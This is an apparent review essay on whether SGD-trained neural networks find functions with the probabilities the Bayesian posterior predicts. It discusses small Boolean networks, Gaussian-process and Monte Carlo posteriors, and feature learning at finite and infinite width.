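In networks small enough to sample at random, training and the posterior give functions similar probabilities, although SGD can make the most common function about twice as likely as the posterior does. These networks have only seven true-or-false inputs, and the direct tests cover only simple target functions. For larger networks, researchers have used Monte Carlo methods, which explore the parameters in a long series of steps, but it is hard to tell whether they have reached the posterior.

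### A network with seven inputs

Seven true-or-false inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations. A function assigns one of two labels to each combination, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues used in 2018 has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and about 2,000 parameters.

Such a network can express every one of these functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a network with n inputs and l hidden layers can do so if each hidden layer has n + 2^(n−1)/l + 1 units, which is exactly 40 for seven inputs and two layers. A function that never turns up must therefore be improbable or hard to reach.

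The small system also avoids the grouping problem of the image experiments. Researchers can record the label for every possible input, so networks grouped together as the same function agree on all of them.

### Averaging over training sets

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose one target function at random and drew many training sets from it, each with 118 of the 128 inputs. The training set doesn't fix the labels of the other ten inputs, so 1,024 functions fit it. They estimated how often training and the posterior produced each function, then averaged over the training sets so that the results would describe the learning methods rather than one training set.

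They trained with Adam and with their modified SGD. Adam succeeded on this network only with squared-error loss. After removing functions that the modified SGD had found only once, they reported close agreement with some scatter.

Although the network in this experiment was small enough to sample directly, the posterior in the comparison still came from the Gaussian process and expectation propagation (EP).

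Averaging over training sets also produces some of the correlation by itself. The target fits every training set. A function with one error, meaning one input where it differs from the target, fits only the training sets that leave that input out, which is 7.8% of them. Functions with two errors fit 0.55%, and those with three fit 0.035%. A function's average probability is the share of training sets it fits, multiplied by its average probability on those sets. That share is the same for training and the posterior, and it is more than 1,000 times larger for the target than for a function with three errors. Even a learner that picked one of the 1,024 fitting functions at random would therefore show some correlation with the posterior. Comparing only functions with the same number of errors would remove most of this effect.

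### Why the spread of the weights mattered

The match was much worse when the Gaussian process's σ_w and σ_b were both 1 than when both were 10. This is compatible with the same paper's finding that the prior hardly depends on the distribution of the parameters, because that finding concerned a curve of probabilities sorted from highest to lowest. Two priors can have the same curve and still assign the high probabilities to different functions.

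The kernel formula shows how the settings could do this. If two inputs each contain four 1s, with two of the 1s in the same positions, a random infinitely wide network gives them the same label about 83% of the time when both settings are 10 and about 92% when both are 1. At the lower setting, the biases in the later layers are larger relative to the signals from the inputs, and a bias tends to push the outputs for all inputs in the same direction. The prior therefore puts more probability on functions that give nearly every input the same label.

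The target was more complex than a constant function. It scored 84 on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how many distinct patterns a compression method needs to reproduce the list of labels. A constant function scores 7, and the highest score Mingard and colleagues saw in a sample of 100 million random lists was 179. A prior that leans towards constant functions might well poorly predict the results of training on this target.

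Valle Pérez and colleagues also considered that SGD might depart from the posterior. The weights of their trained image classifiers had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed. With the smaller value, their theoretical upper limit on test error rose above 50%, which is useless for a task with two classes. They thought SGD might therefore favour better solutions than random sampling does, perhaps because it finds flat regions more often than their volume predicts. They also warned that the best prior can't be inferred directly from the trained weights, because their variance depends partly on the shape of the zero-error region.

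### Ten billion random networks

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Mingard and colleagues compared training with a posterior estimated without a Gaussian process. They drew the parameters of the same small network at random ten billion times, with both settings at 1, and kept only the draws that correctly labelled all 32 inputs in a fixed training set. Each remaining draw is an exact sample from the posterior under the 0-1 likelihood, so the only error in the estimated probabilities comes from the limited number of samples.

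They tested seven target functions and showed detailed results for three, with complexities of 28, 28 and 35. For all seven, the SGD probabilities correlated with those from direct sampling and were of a similar order of magnitude. With CE loss, SGD consistently gave the most likely functions more probability, by about a factor of two.

This difference is small compared with the range of the probabilities, but Mingard and colleagues note that it can significantly change the average error, because it applies to the dominant function. For example, if the dominant function makes no errors and has 30% of the posterior probability, and the others average 10% error, the posterior's average error is 7%. If SGD doubles the dominant function's share to 60%, the average error falls to 4%. The direct comparison is good evidence that SGD and the posterior favour the same functions, but also that SGD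 has a bias of its own, at least with CE loss.

The setting of 1 gave the worse correlation in 2018, so its success here suggests that a small variance doesn't always weaken the match. The worse correlation may have come from EP, the more complicated target or the different optimisers, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which.

### What direct sampling reveals about the approximations

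Direct sampling also made it possible to check both versions of the Gaussian-process posterior against a finite network. EP gave probabilities close to the sampled ones for the simplest targets but greatly underestimated them for more complicated targets. For the most complicated targets, sampling from the EP posterior never produced the same function twice.

EP spread the probability over far too many functions, so its samples did not repeat the common functions as they would have if EP had only made every probability too small by the same factor. Rescaling can't fix this error. Mingard and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion that EP causes most of the mismatch in the image experiments, and suggest that the true match for CE loss may be a lot closer than their plots show.

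That conclusion is plausible, but it could understate how far SGD departs from the posterior. Even with a posterior that doesn't depend on EP, SGD produced the leading functions with twice the probability the posterior gave them. Some of the gap in the image experiments could also come from SGD, and a poor approximation would make that hard to detect.

The squared-error posterior did better than EP. Its probabilities correlated reasonably well with those from direct sampling, even though direct sampling used the 0-1 likelihood, and also correlated with the results of SGD trained on squared error. This suggests that neither the infinite width nor the different likelihood introduces much error here, even though the hidden layers have only 40 units. That is reassuring about the main digit experiment, which also used the squared-error posterior. Mingard and colleagues caution that the system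 is a toy model and leave open how large EP's errors are in realistic networks.

### Why the targets had to be simple

Direct sampling works only if enough random networks fit the training set. If all 2^32 ways to label 32 inputs were equally likely, about two in ten billion random networks would fit any given labeling. The prior strongly favours simple labelings, so fewer networks would usually fit a complicated one.

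Mingard and colleagues therefore picked targets that had already appeared fairly often among random networks. Every random network that computes the target also fits the training set, so if the target has a prior probability of one in a million, ten billion draws will include at least about 10,000 networks that fit.

Few functions are this probable. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, the prior closely follows Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank:

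P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

Under this formula, only about 11,000 of the 3.4 × 10^38 functions have a probability of at least one in a million.

This selection makes agreement more likely. The prior already favours a target that random networks often compute, so after 32 examples the posterior should concentrate on the target and a few similar functions. The argument from volumes predicts the best match in this situation, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where the prior fits the data badly. It can't explain why training on digits with 20% random labels produced so many functions that were missing from the posterior sample.

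Direct sampling could handle complicated targets if the training set were smaller. Sixteen training inputs have only 65,536 possible labelings, so ten billion draws would fit an average labeling about 150,000 times. The posterior would then spread over too many functions for researchers to count how often each complete list of labels appears, but they could compare the labels on ten or so held-out inputs instead. This would test whether the match fails on a complicated target even when the posterior is exact.

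### Harder targets, compared by complexity

The 2023 follow-up on tanh networks includes harder targets, at the cost of a coarser comparison. Mingard and colleagues computed 100 million random networks with ten layers of 40 units and recorded how often each level of complexity K appeared. This gave them a prior P(K) from finite networks, with no Gaussian process. They then predicted the outcome of training on m examples with

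P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the fraction of all 128 inputs that a function labels wrongly, and the average is over the five most accurate functions at complexity K. The second factor approximates the chance that such a function fits a random training set. Using one or 50 functions instead of five made little difference to the predictions.

The approximation assumes that the same input can be drawn twice for the training set, but the training inputs are all different. With 64 training examples, it gives a function with five errors an 8% chance of fitting them, while the exact chance is about 3%. The approximation therefore overstates the probability of functions with several errors, although its predictions still captured the main trends in the trained networks.

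For squared-error loss, an appendix compares the formula's prediction with a Gaussian-process posterior and the results of training a ten-layer network of width 64 with Adam. The comparison covers every combination of three target complexities (31.5, 66.5 and 101.5) and three training-set sizes (32, 64 and 100 inputs). To sample the Gaussian process, the researchers trained only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer, the case in which gradient descent provably samples from the posterior. Neither changing the loss nor using the Gaussian process significantly affected the agreement with the formula.

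In the 2025 version, Mingard and colleagues infer that network size is not an important factor at this level of detail. That level is coarse, because complexity scores for these functions come in steps of 3.5, which allows only about 50 values between 7 and 179. Matching a distribution over 50 values is much easier than matching the probabilities of individual functions. The appendix to the 2020 paper compared individual functions on simple targets, and the later work compared levels of complexity on harder ones. Neither tested individual functions on hard targets with an exact posterior.

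The later experiments are more informative about what happens when the prior is bad. With large initial weights, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complicated functions that together they outweighed the simple ones. The trained networks then typically learned functions more complicated than the target. If SGD itself had a strong bias toward simplicity, the learned functions should have been simpler. However, the larger weights also change where training starts and how it proceeds, so the experiment doesn't vary the prior alone.

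Other parts of training can add a preference for simplicity. In his 2025 thesis, Mingard studies networks with discrete weights, where each network corresponds to a logical formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or". The length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weights that can express it, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, also penalises long formulas. Weight decay significantly improved generalisation in these networks. A posterior based only on the untrained network would not include this effect, so a fair comparison would have to add the same penalty.

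### Monte Carlo posteriors

Drawing random parameters until some fit thousands of examples would take too long for image classifiers. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead move repeatedly from one setting of the parameters to another, using rules designed so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Langevin methods add noise to gradient steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the parameters like a rolling ball, so they can travel far between samples. These methods sample the finite network itself, so they don't rely on an infinite-width approximation.

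The early results seemed to conflict with the close match on digits. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) found that predictions averaged over posterior samples were worse than those of an ordinary network trained with SGD. Making the posterior sharper, or "colder", improved the predictions. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that this study found more significant differences than work using Gaussian processes had.

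The averaging makes the result more striking, because if SGD runs were like posterior samples, an average over the posterior should usually beat a single run. For example, suppose networks mislabel three images with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 10%. A single network makes 0.8 errors on average, but a majority vote among many independent networks makes none.

But the two studies used different posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues used a likelihood based on cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of a network that mislabels a training example but doesn't rule it out. Mingard and colleagues used a 0-1 likelihood, which does rule it out. They describe it as a kind of "low temperature" version of cross-entropy, so their posterior may be closer to the colder one that performed well. A failure of the ordinary cross-entropy posterior therefore doesn't directly contradict their result.

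Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image and film-review classifiers in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They attributed most of the benefit of colder posteriors to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Averaging predictions over their samples was more accurate than standard training on ordinary test data, but less accurate on corrupted images. These accuracy comparisons don't show how often SGD and the posterior produce the same function.

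### Did the sampler reach the posterior?

The gap on corrupted images could reflect a fault in the sampling. To check, Izmailov and colleagues ran several chains and calculated R-hat, which compares the variation across all the chains with the variation inside a single one and is close to 1 if the chains look alike. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. For the weights, most R-hat values were small but some were very large, so the chains had settled in different parts of parameter space.

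One objection is that similar predictions don't prove that the chains sampled the posterior properly, because the posterior is a distribution over parameters. Simple functions have high probability because a large volume of parameters computes them. If the chains spent too little time in those large regions, they would overrepresent functions that generalise badly and make the posterior appear to generalise worse than it does.

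Despite the large R-hat values for the weights, the chains could still have sampled functions correctly. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged. A layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10^47 equivalent orderings, too many for any chain to visit them all, so chains that sample the same functions could differ completely in their individual weights.

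The good R-hat values for the predictions don't settle the question either, because R-hat compares the chains only with one another. If a region with 90% of the posterior probability is very hard to enter, every chain could miss it, and they would all still agree, giving an R-hat close to 1. Getting stuck like this is a more likely fault than jumping too freely between regions, because a correctly built chain that moved freely would spend the right amount of time in each.

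Researchers could test the samplers on the seven-input network, because ten billion random draws already give a nearly exact posterior for some targets. If a Monte Carlo method reproduced those probabilities, its results on larger networks would be more believable, although it could still get stuck there.

Sampling from the posterior remains difficult in newer work. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* states that Langevin methods sample from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a Langevin sampler on two crescent-shaped groups of points, but they approximated only the local posterior. SGD's solutions tended to lie where the local learning coefficient was low, which roughly means that a relatively large volume of nearby parameters has almost the same error. This fits the idea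 that volume influences which solutions training finds, but a local sampler can't show whether SGD reaches distant regions as often as the posterior predicts.

Two lines of work avoid long chains. One samples random networks until it finds some that fit a few images, and the other estimates the volume of parameters around a network that SGD found.

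## Does the Gaussian process stand in for networks that learn features?

On handwritten digits, the Gaussian process is a fairly good stand-in for a trained network, but it fails badly on tasks where a network has to discover which combinations of inputs matter. On one such artificial task, a network trained on 20,000 examples makes almost no error, and a counting argument shows that the Gaussian process for a fully connected network can't reach a similarly low error. Randomly sampled networks of finite width might still do well on this task, because sampling can select useful inner layers, but sampling networks of that size is infeasible.

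### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A network learns features when training changes its inner layers so that they represent useful properties of the data. In an image classifier, one unit might come to respond to wheels and another to windscreens, and a later layer could combine their outputs to recognise cars.

An NNGP can't learn features because its kernel is fixed before it receives any labels. The kernel gives two photographs the same similarity whether the task is to sort pictures by subject or by brightness. The labels affect the predictions but not how similarity is measured, as in a network that trains only its last layer.

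In a forum debate with Mingard, a commenter called interstice argued that the close match on digits might reflect an easy task, on which features hardly matter. On this view, Gaussian processes and trained networks perform similarly on simple problems but could perform differently on harder ones. Interstice gave the example of a network in which SGD develops a single unit that detects cars. A Gaussian process would have to approximate that unit with a huge combination of random functions, which might match it on the training images but be less reliable on new ones. Interstice admitted that this was partly conjecture. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post that explains the research, includes a caveat, added after a comment by interstice, that the experiments were relatively small and the results might not hold for larger networks and problems.

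Mingard replied that he used the Gaussian process only to measure how much parameter space each function occupies near the point where training starts. On this view, it doesn't matter that the Gaussian process has no learned features, just as it doesn't matter that it has no layers. The reply works if the measurement is accurate for the finite network. The seven-input experiments support its accuracy for simple targets, but they don't cover tasks that depend on learned features.

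### Gaussian processes for larger networks

A newsletter reviewer thought that approximating random sampling with a Gaussian process was delicate, and doubted that the approximation would apply to real neural networks. Skalse answered that researchers had already used Gaussian processes for MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, all substantial image classifiers, and that the Gaussian processes seemed to work well.

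*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) tested 19 architectures, including those three networks, on five image datasets. It used the Gaussian process to calculate P(S), the prior probability of fitting the training set, and then used P(S) to calculate an upper limit on test error.

The reasoning behind such a limit is fairly simple. P(S) equals the probability of getting the first training label right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. If a typical label has a probability ε of being wrong, then P(S) is about (1 − ε)^m for m examples. Leaving out some smaller terms, this gives

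−ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/P(S)) / m

For example, with 10,000 examples and a P(S) of 10^-300, ε is about 6.7%. The real error after training should be lower, because this average includes the early examples, when the learner had seen little data.

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran over 1,000 experiments, varying the data, the architecture and the size of the training set, and the error bound followed the actual errors well. It also reflected differences between two kinds of pooling. So Skalse was right that the method gives useful results for large architectures.

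But this is a test of error rates, which gives little evidence about how often each function appears. P(S) is a single number, and very different distributions over the fitting functions are compatible with it. The calculation also doesn't involve SGD. Mingard and colleagues describe the bound as a limit on the average error of functions sampled from the posterior. Applying it to a network trained with SGD assumes that SGD is at least roughly as accurate as the posterior, which is part of what the function counts were meant to establish. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that their approach can't capture the effects of width or of the optimiser. One of them also conceded in the forum debate that the tasks were still small.

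### Freezing the inner layers

In one reply, Mingard suggested that features may not contribute to the inductive bias at all. Suppose we draw the inner layers at random, freeze them, and sample only the last layer until the network fits the training set. He argued that, on average, this gives exactly the same posterior over functions as sampling the whole network, whatever its width. If he is right, a learner that samples functions in proportion to their volume in parameter space gains nothing by adjusting its inner layers.

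Features would then matter only for expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent. A narrow network with random inner layers may be unable to fit the data by adjusting only its last layer, so it has to learn features, while a very wide one has enough random features to fit the data without learning any. Mingard pointed out that ImageNet pictures contain about 200,000 numbers each, while the layers of ResNet18, a common classifier for them, are at least 100 times narrower.

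Interstice accepted the claim about freezing and turned it around, as an even better argument that randomly sampled networks don't learn features. But the claim is wrong for finite networks in general. Write h for the parameters of the inner layers, and P(S|h) for the chance that a random last layer on top of them fits S. The true posterior is

P_B(f|S) = ∫ P(f|h, S) P(h|S) dh, where P(h|S) = P(h) P(S|h) / P(S)

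Inner layers therefore count in proportion to how easily they fit the training set. If one freezes a single draw and keeps sampling the last layer until something fits, the result is instead

P_frozen(f|S) = ∫ P(f|h, S) P(h) dh

and the factor P(S|h) has gone. Mingard noted that inner layers that make a perfect fit impossible drop out. That is true, but the posterior also distinguishes between inner layers that fit one time in ten and those that fit one time in 10,000. Freezing gives both the same weight.

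Suppose that 1% of random inner layers happen to contain a useful feature:

| | Useful inner layers | Other inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random draws | 1% | 99% |
| Chance that a random last layer fits S | 10% | 0.01% |
| Held-out accuracy when it fits | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the true posterior | 91% | 9% |
| Share with frozen inner layers | 1% | 99% |

Sampling the whole network gives an average accuracy of 95.5%, while freezing the inner layers gives 50.5%. Drawing new inner layers after every failed attempt could repair the procedure, but then nothing is frozen and the procedure is ordinary rejection sampling.

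The two methods coincide when P(S|h) hardly varies between draws. This happens at infinite width, where the random features average out and every draw gives the same kernel. Interstice later found a paper that derives the same conclusion from the posterior over weights, in which every layer except the last keeps its prior distribution.

The "hardly varies" condition is hard for a finite network to meet when there is a lot of data. If the average log probability per training label differs by just 0.001 between two sets of inner layers, the total difference over 10,000 examples is 10, which makes the training labels about 22,000 times as probable under one set as under the other. Layers that look wide enough for a few dozen examples may therefore be too narrow for 10,000.

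Correcting the argument helps Mingard's broader position. If random sampling tends to select inner layers that make the data easy to fit, it can in a sense learn features without gradients. He suggested something similar when he said that a barely adequate network would need early layers very different from random ones, even if it were trained by random sampling. The correction is a problem for the Gaussian process, which leaves out this selection. A trained network could differ from the NNGP posterior and still agree with the posterior of the finite network.

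### When the Gaussian process predicts worse

Another objection came up in a forum discussion about whether neural networks are a success for Bayesian or frequentist statistics. One commenter argued that the Gaussian process in these experiments predicts less well than the network, so the network's resemblance to it can't explain why the network predicts well. The person who had cited the work in favour of the Bayesian view changed their mind about its relevance.

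The premise is false for the main digit experiment, because the Gaussian-process posterior made slightly fewer errors than SGD. Other optimisers did slightly better than the posterior.

The premise is more accurate for harder data. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with NNGP and NTK predictions on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their basic networks used a small learning rate and no weight decay. The accuracies in the table are the best they obtained for each type of kernel, using altered copies of the training images. The last column is for the basic comparison, which did not use these copies.

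| Architecture | Best NNGP | Best NTK | More accurate in the basic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 61.5% | Kernels |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2% | 70.5% | Kernels |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 84.8% | 83.7% | Trained networks |

(Global average pooling replaces each filter's outputs by their average over the whole image.)

Architecture matters even when features are fixed, since the NNGP for the pooled network was 22 percentage points more accurate than the NNGP for the fully connected network. The NNGP usually did better than the NTK. Interstice had assumed the opposite, and another participant in the debate cited this study in reply.

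A kernel's prediction is the *mean* of its posterior, while a single trained network is more like one draw, with random variation that the mean doesn't have. The first two rows are therefore not evidence that the posterior is better than SGD. Lee and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed the gap with the kernels, which is what should happen if training runs resemble posterior draws.

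The pooled networks don't fit this picture. A single one beat the kernels in the basic comparison, and averages of several did significantly better than the best kernel. Random variation can't explain this, because averaging has removed most of it from both the networks' and the kernels' predictions. For these networks, the average function that training produces must therefore differ from the posterior mean. The difference isn't necessarily large, since better image preprocessing reduced the kernels' deficit to one or two points. But by then the kernels were also using a noise level that the researchers had tuned for accuracy.

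Convolutional networks without pooling reveal a more specific omission. Because their filters slide across the image, shifting an object shifts the response inside the network. At infinite width, this property has no effect at all on the network's outputs. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the test images are shifted. A wide network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, whereas a narrow network with weight decay lost it much more slowly. Weight decay combined with early stopping also raised the accuracy of these convolutional networks by 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake both kernels. (Early stopping means that these networks did not fit all the training data, so the posterior in Mingard and colleagues' experiments doesn't strictly apply to them.)

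So the objection is too strong for digits and partly right for photographs. A Gaussian process with 85% accuracy on ten classes can still explain much of what a similar network does, but not the network's advantage over it.

### Where a fixed kernel must fail

Mingard and Louis later helped to study tasks on which the difference is enormous. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on a "staircase" function of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. The target uses only eight of them:

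f(z) = z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇

One can order the eight terms so that each adds exactly one new input. A network can first learn that z₇ matters, then use it to learn z₂z₇, and continue term by term to the product of seven inputs.

Up to about 1,000 training examples, the network and its NTK had similar errors. Beyond that, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower. With 20,000 examples, a network with layers of 2,000 units had a test loss of 0.0000002, compared with 6.4 for one trained on shuffled labels. The same kind of gap between network and NTK appeared for polynomials that depend on only three directions in a 20-dimensional space.

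These experiments used the NTK, but the NNGP has the same weakness. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on dot products, which here means the number of positions in which two inputs agree. It therefore treats all 2,035,800 products of seven of the 30 inputs alike. A kernel's mean prediction is a weighted sum of one function per training example, so with 20,000 examples it can capture, on average, at most 20,000/2,035,800 of any particular product, or about 1%. The Gaussian process would miss nearly all of the last term, which alone would contribute about 0.99 to the mean-squared error. Göring and colleagues also list proofs that there is a gap for staircase functions with any kernel.

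This is strong evidence against the idea that learned features only make a network more expressive. An infinitely wide network is already expressive enough, yet the kernel fails because it generalises in the wrong way. Göring and colleagues also found that, once the layers were wide enough, widening them further barely changed the network's error, so extra width didn't make learned features unnecessary.

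On the photographs in CIFAR-10, by contrast, a deep image classifier and its NTK had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 training examples. Göring and colleagues attribute this to how well the kernel suits the task, since the patterns it learns fastest account for much of what separates the classes. Most of the digit experiments used 10,000 examples or fewer on an easier task, which supports interstice's suspicion that feature learning mattered little in them. However, the threshold depends on the task and the network, so we can't assume that the CIFAR-10 figure applies to the digit experiments.

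Nor can one settle the matter by checking whether the inner layers changed. Göring and colleagues measured how much each network's kernel moved during training. On CIFAR-10, it moved in much the same way for correct labels as for shuffled ones, from which a network can learn nothing useful. On the staircase task, the two cases initially looked different, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and hardly affected the error. They therefore recommend measuring what the features achieve:

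Δ(m) = error of the NTK − error of the trained network

for a training set of size m. The digit network's inner layers may have changed a great deal without making it any more accurate than its Gaussian process.

Nobody has counted functions on the staircase task. A useful experiment would compare the labels that trained networks and the Gaussian process give to a few held-out inputs, first with 500 training examples and then with 5,000. The Gaussian process should match the networks much less well with 5,000, the opposite of what happened with digits. A mismatch wouldn't show whether the finite network's own posterior had also failed, because that posterior might select the right inner layers, which the Gaussian process can't do.

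### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Infinitely wide networks can learn features. Yang and Hu (2020) showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that whether they do depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width.

In a network with a single hidden layer of n units, the NTK's scaling gives the output weights a typical size of 1/√n, and a training step changes each hidden unit's activity by about 1/√n. Each change shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the effects of all n changes on the output add up, so the output still changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. A very wide network can therefore learn while its features barely change.

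Yang and Hu start with output weights of about 1/n and use larger steps for the earlier layer. Each hidden unit's activity then changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the layer's width, so the output again changes by n × 1 × 1/n = 1. They prove that for a broad family of scalings, in every stable infinite-width limit where the network learns anything, it either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel if the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable at infinite width. They point out that networks of ordinary width can still learn features under the standard scaling.

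Their result creates a problem for the claim that the posterior determines what SGD finds. At initialization, a network with their scaling differs from a standard one only in having smaller output weights. Shrinking those weights doesn't change any label, so both networks have the same prior over functions and the same posterior under the 0-1 likelihood. But only the network with their scaling learns features in the infinite-width limit. On a task where feature learning changes the predicted labels, the posterior can't match both networks.

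In the limit with feature learning, the network's initial output shrinks to zero, and training on the same sequence of examples produces the same function from every random initialization. Yang and Hu call this "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective", in contrast to the NNGP. The trained network's labels could still agree with the posterior when nearly all of the posterior probability is on a single function, but training would not reproduce any remaining uncertainty.

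They tested their limit on tasks that rely on features from earlier training. In one, a network learned to represent words as lists of numbers and then had to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The network scored 41.6% with 256 hidden units, 42.6% with 1,024 and 43.3% at infinite width, while the NNGP and NTK scored 0%. The kernels were bound to fail because the task directly tests the internal representation, and theirs is random, so their scores don't show that they would predict labels badly.

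In another task, which does involve labels, a network trained on many alphabets had to classify new examples of five unfamiliar characters, given one example of each. A linear network with just eight hidden units was right about 65% of the time, compared with 42% for its infinitely wide kernel version and 20% for guessing. A network with eight hidden units is not very expressive, so its advantage must come from what it learned from the training alphabets.

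One participant in the forum debate suggested that a Gaussian process could also transfer knowledge, by using its posterior from one dataset as the prior for the next. That would work if both datasets concerned the same output. But a task with new classes usually needs new outputs, and an NNGP treats separate outputs as independent, so the earlier data would not help. Yang and Hu proved a similar result for fixed-kernel limits, in which pretraining is no better than a random start once a new output layer replaces the old one. Large language models remain untested, because they depend heavily on pretraining and Mingard and colleagues record a function only when the network fits its training data perfectly. A model that sees each text only once may never reach that point.
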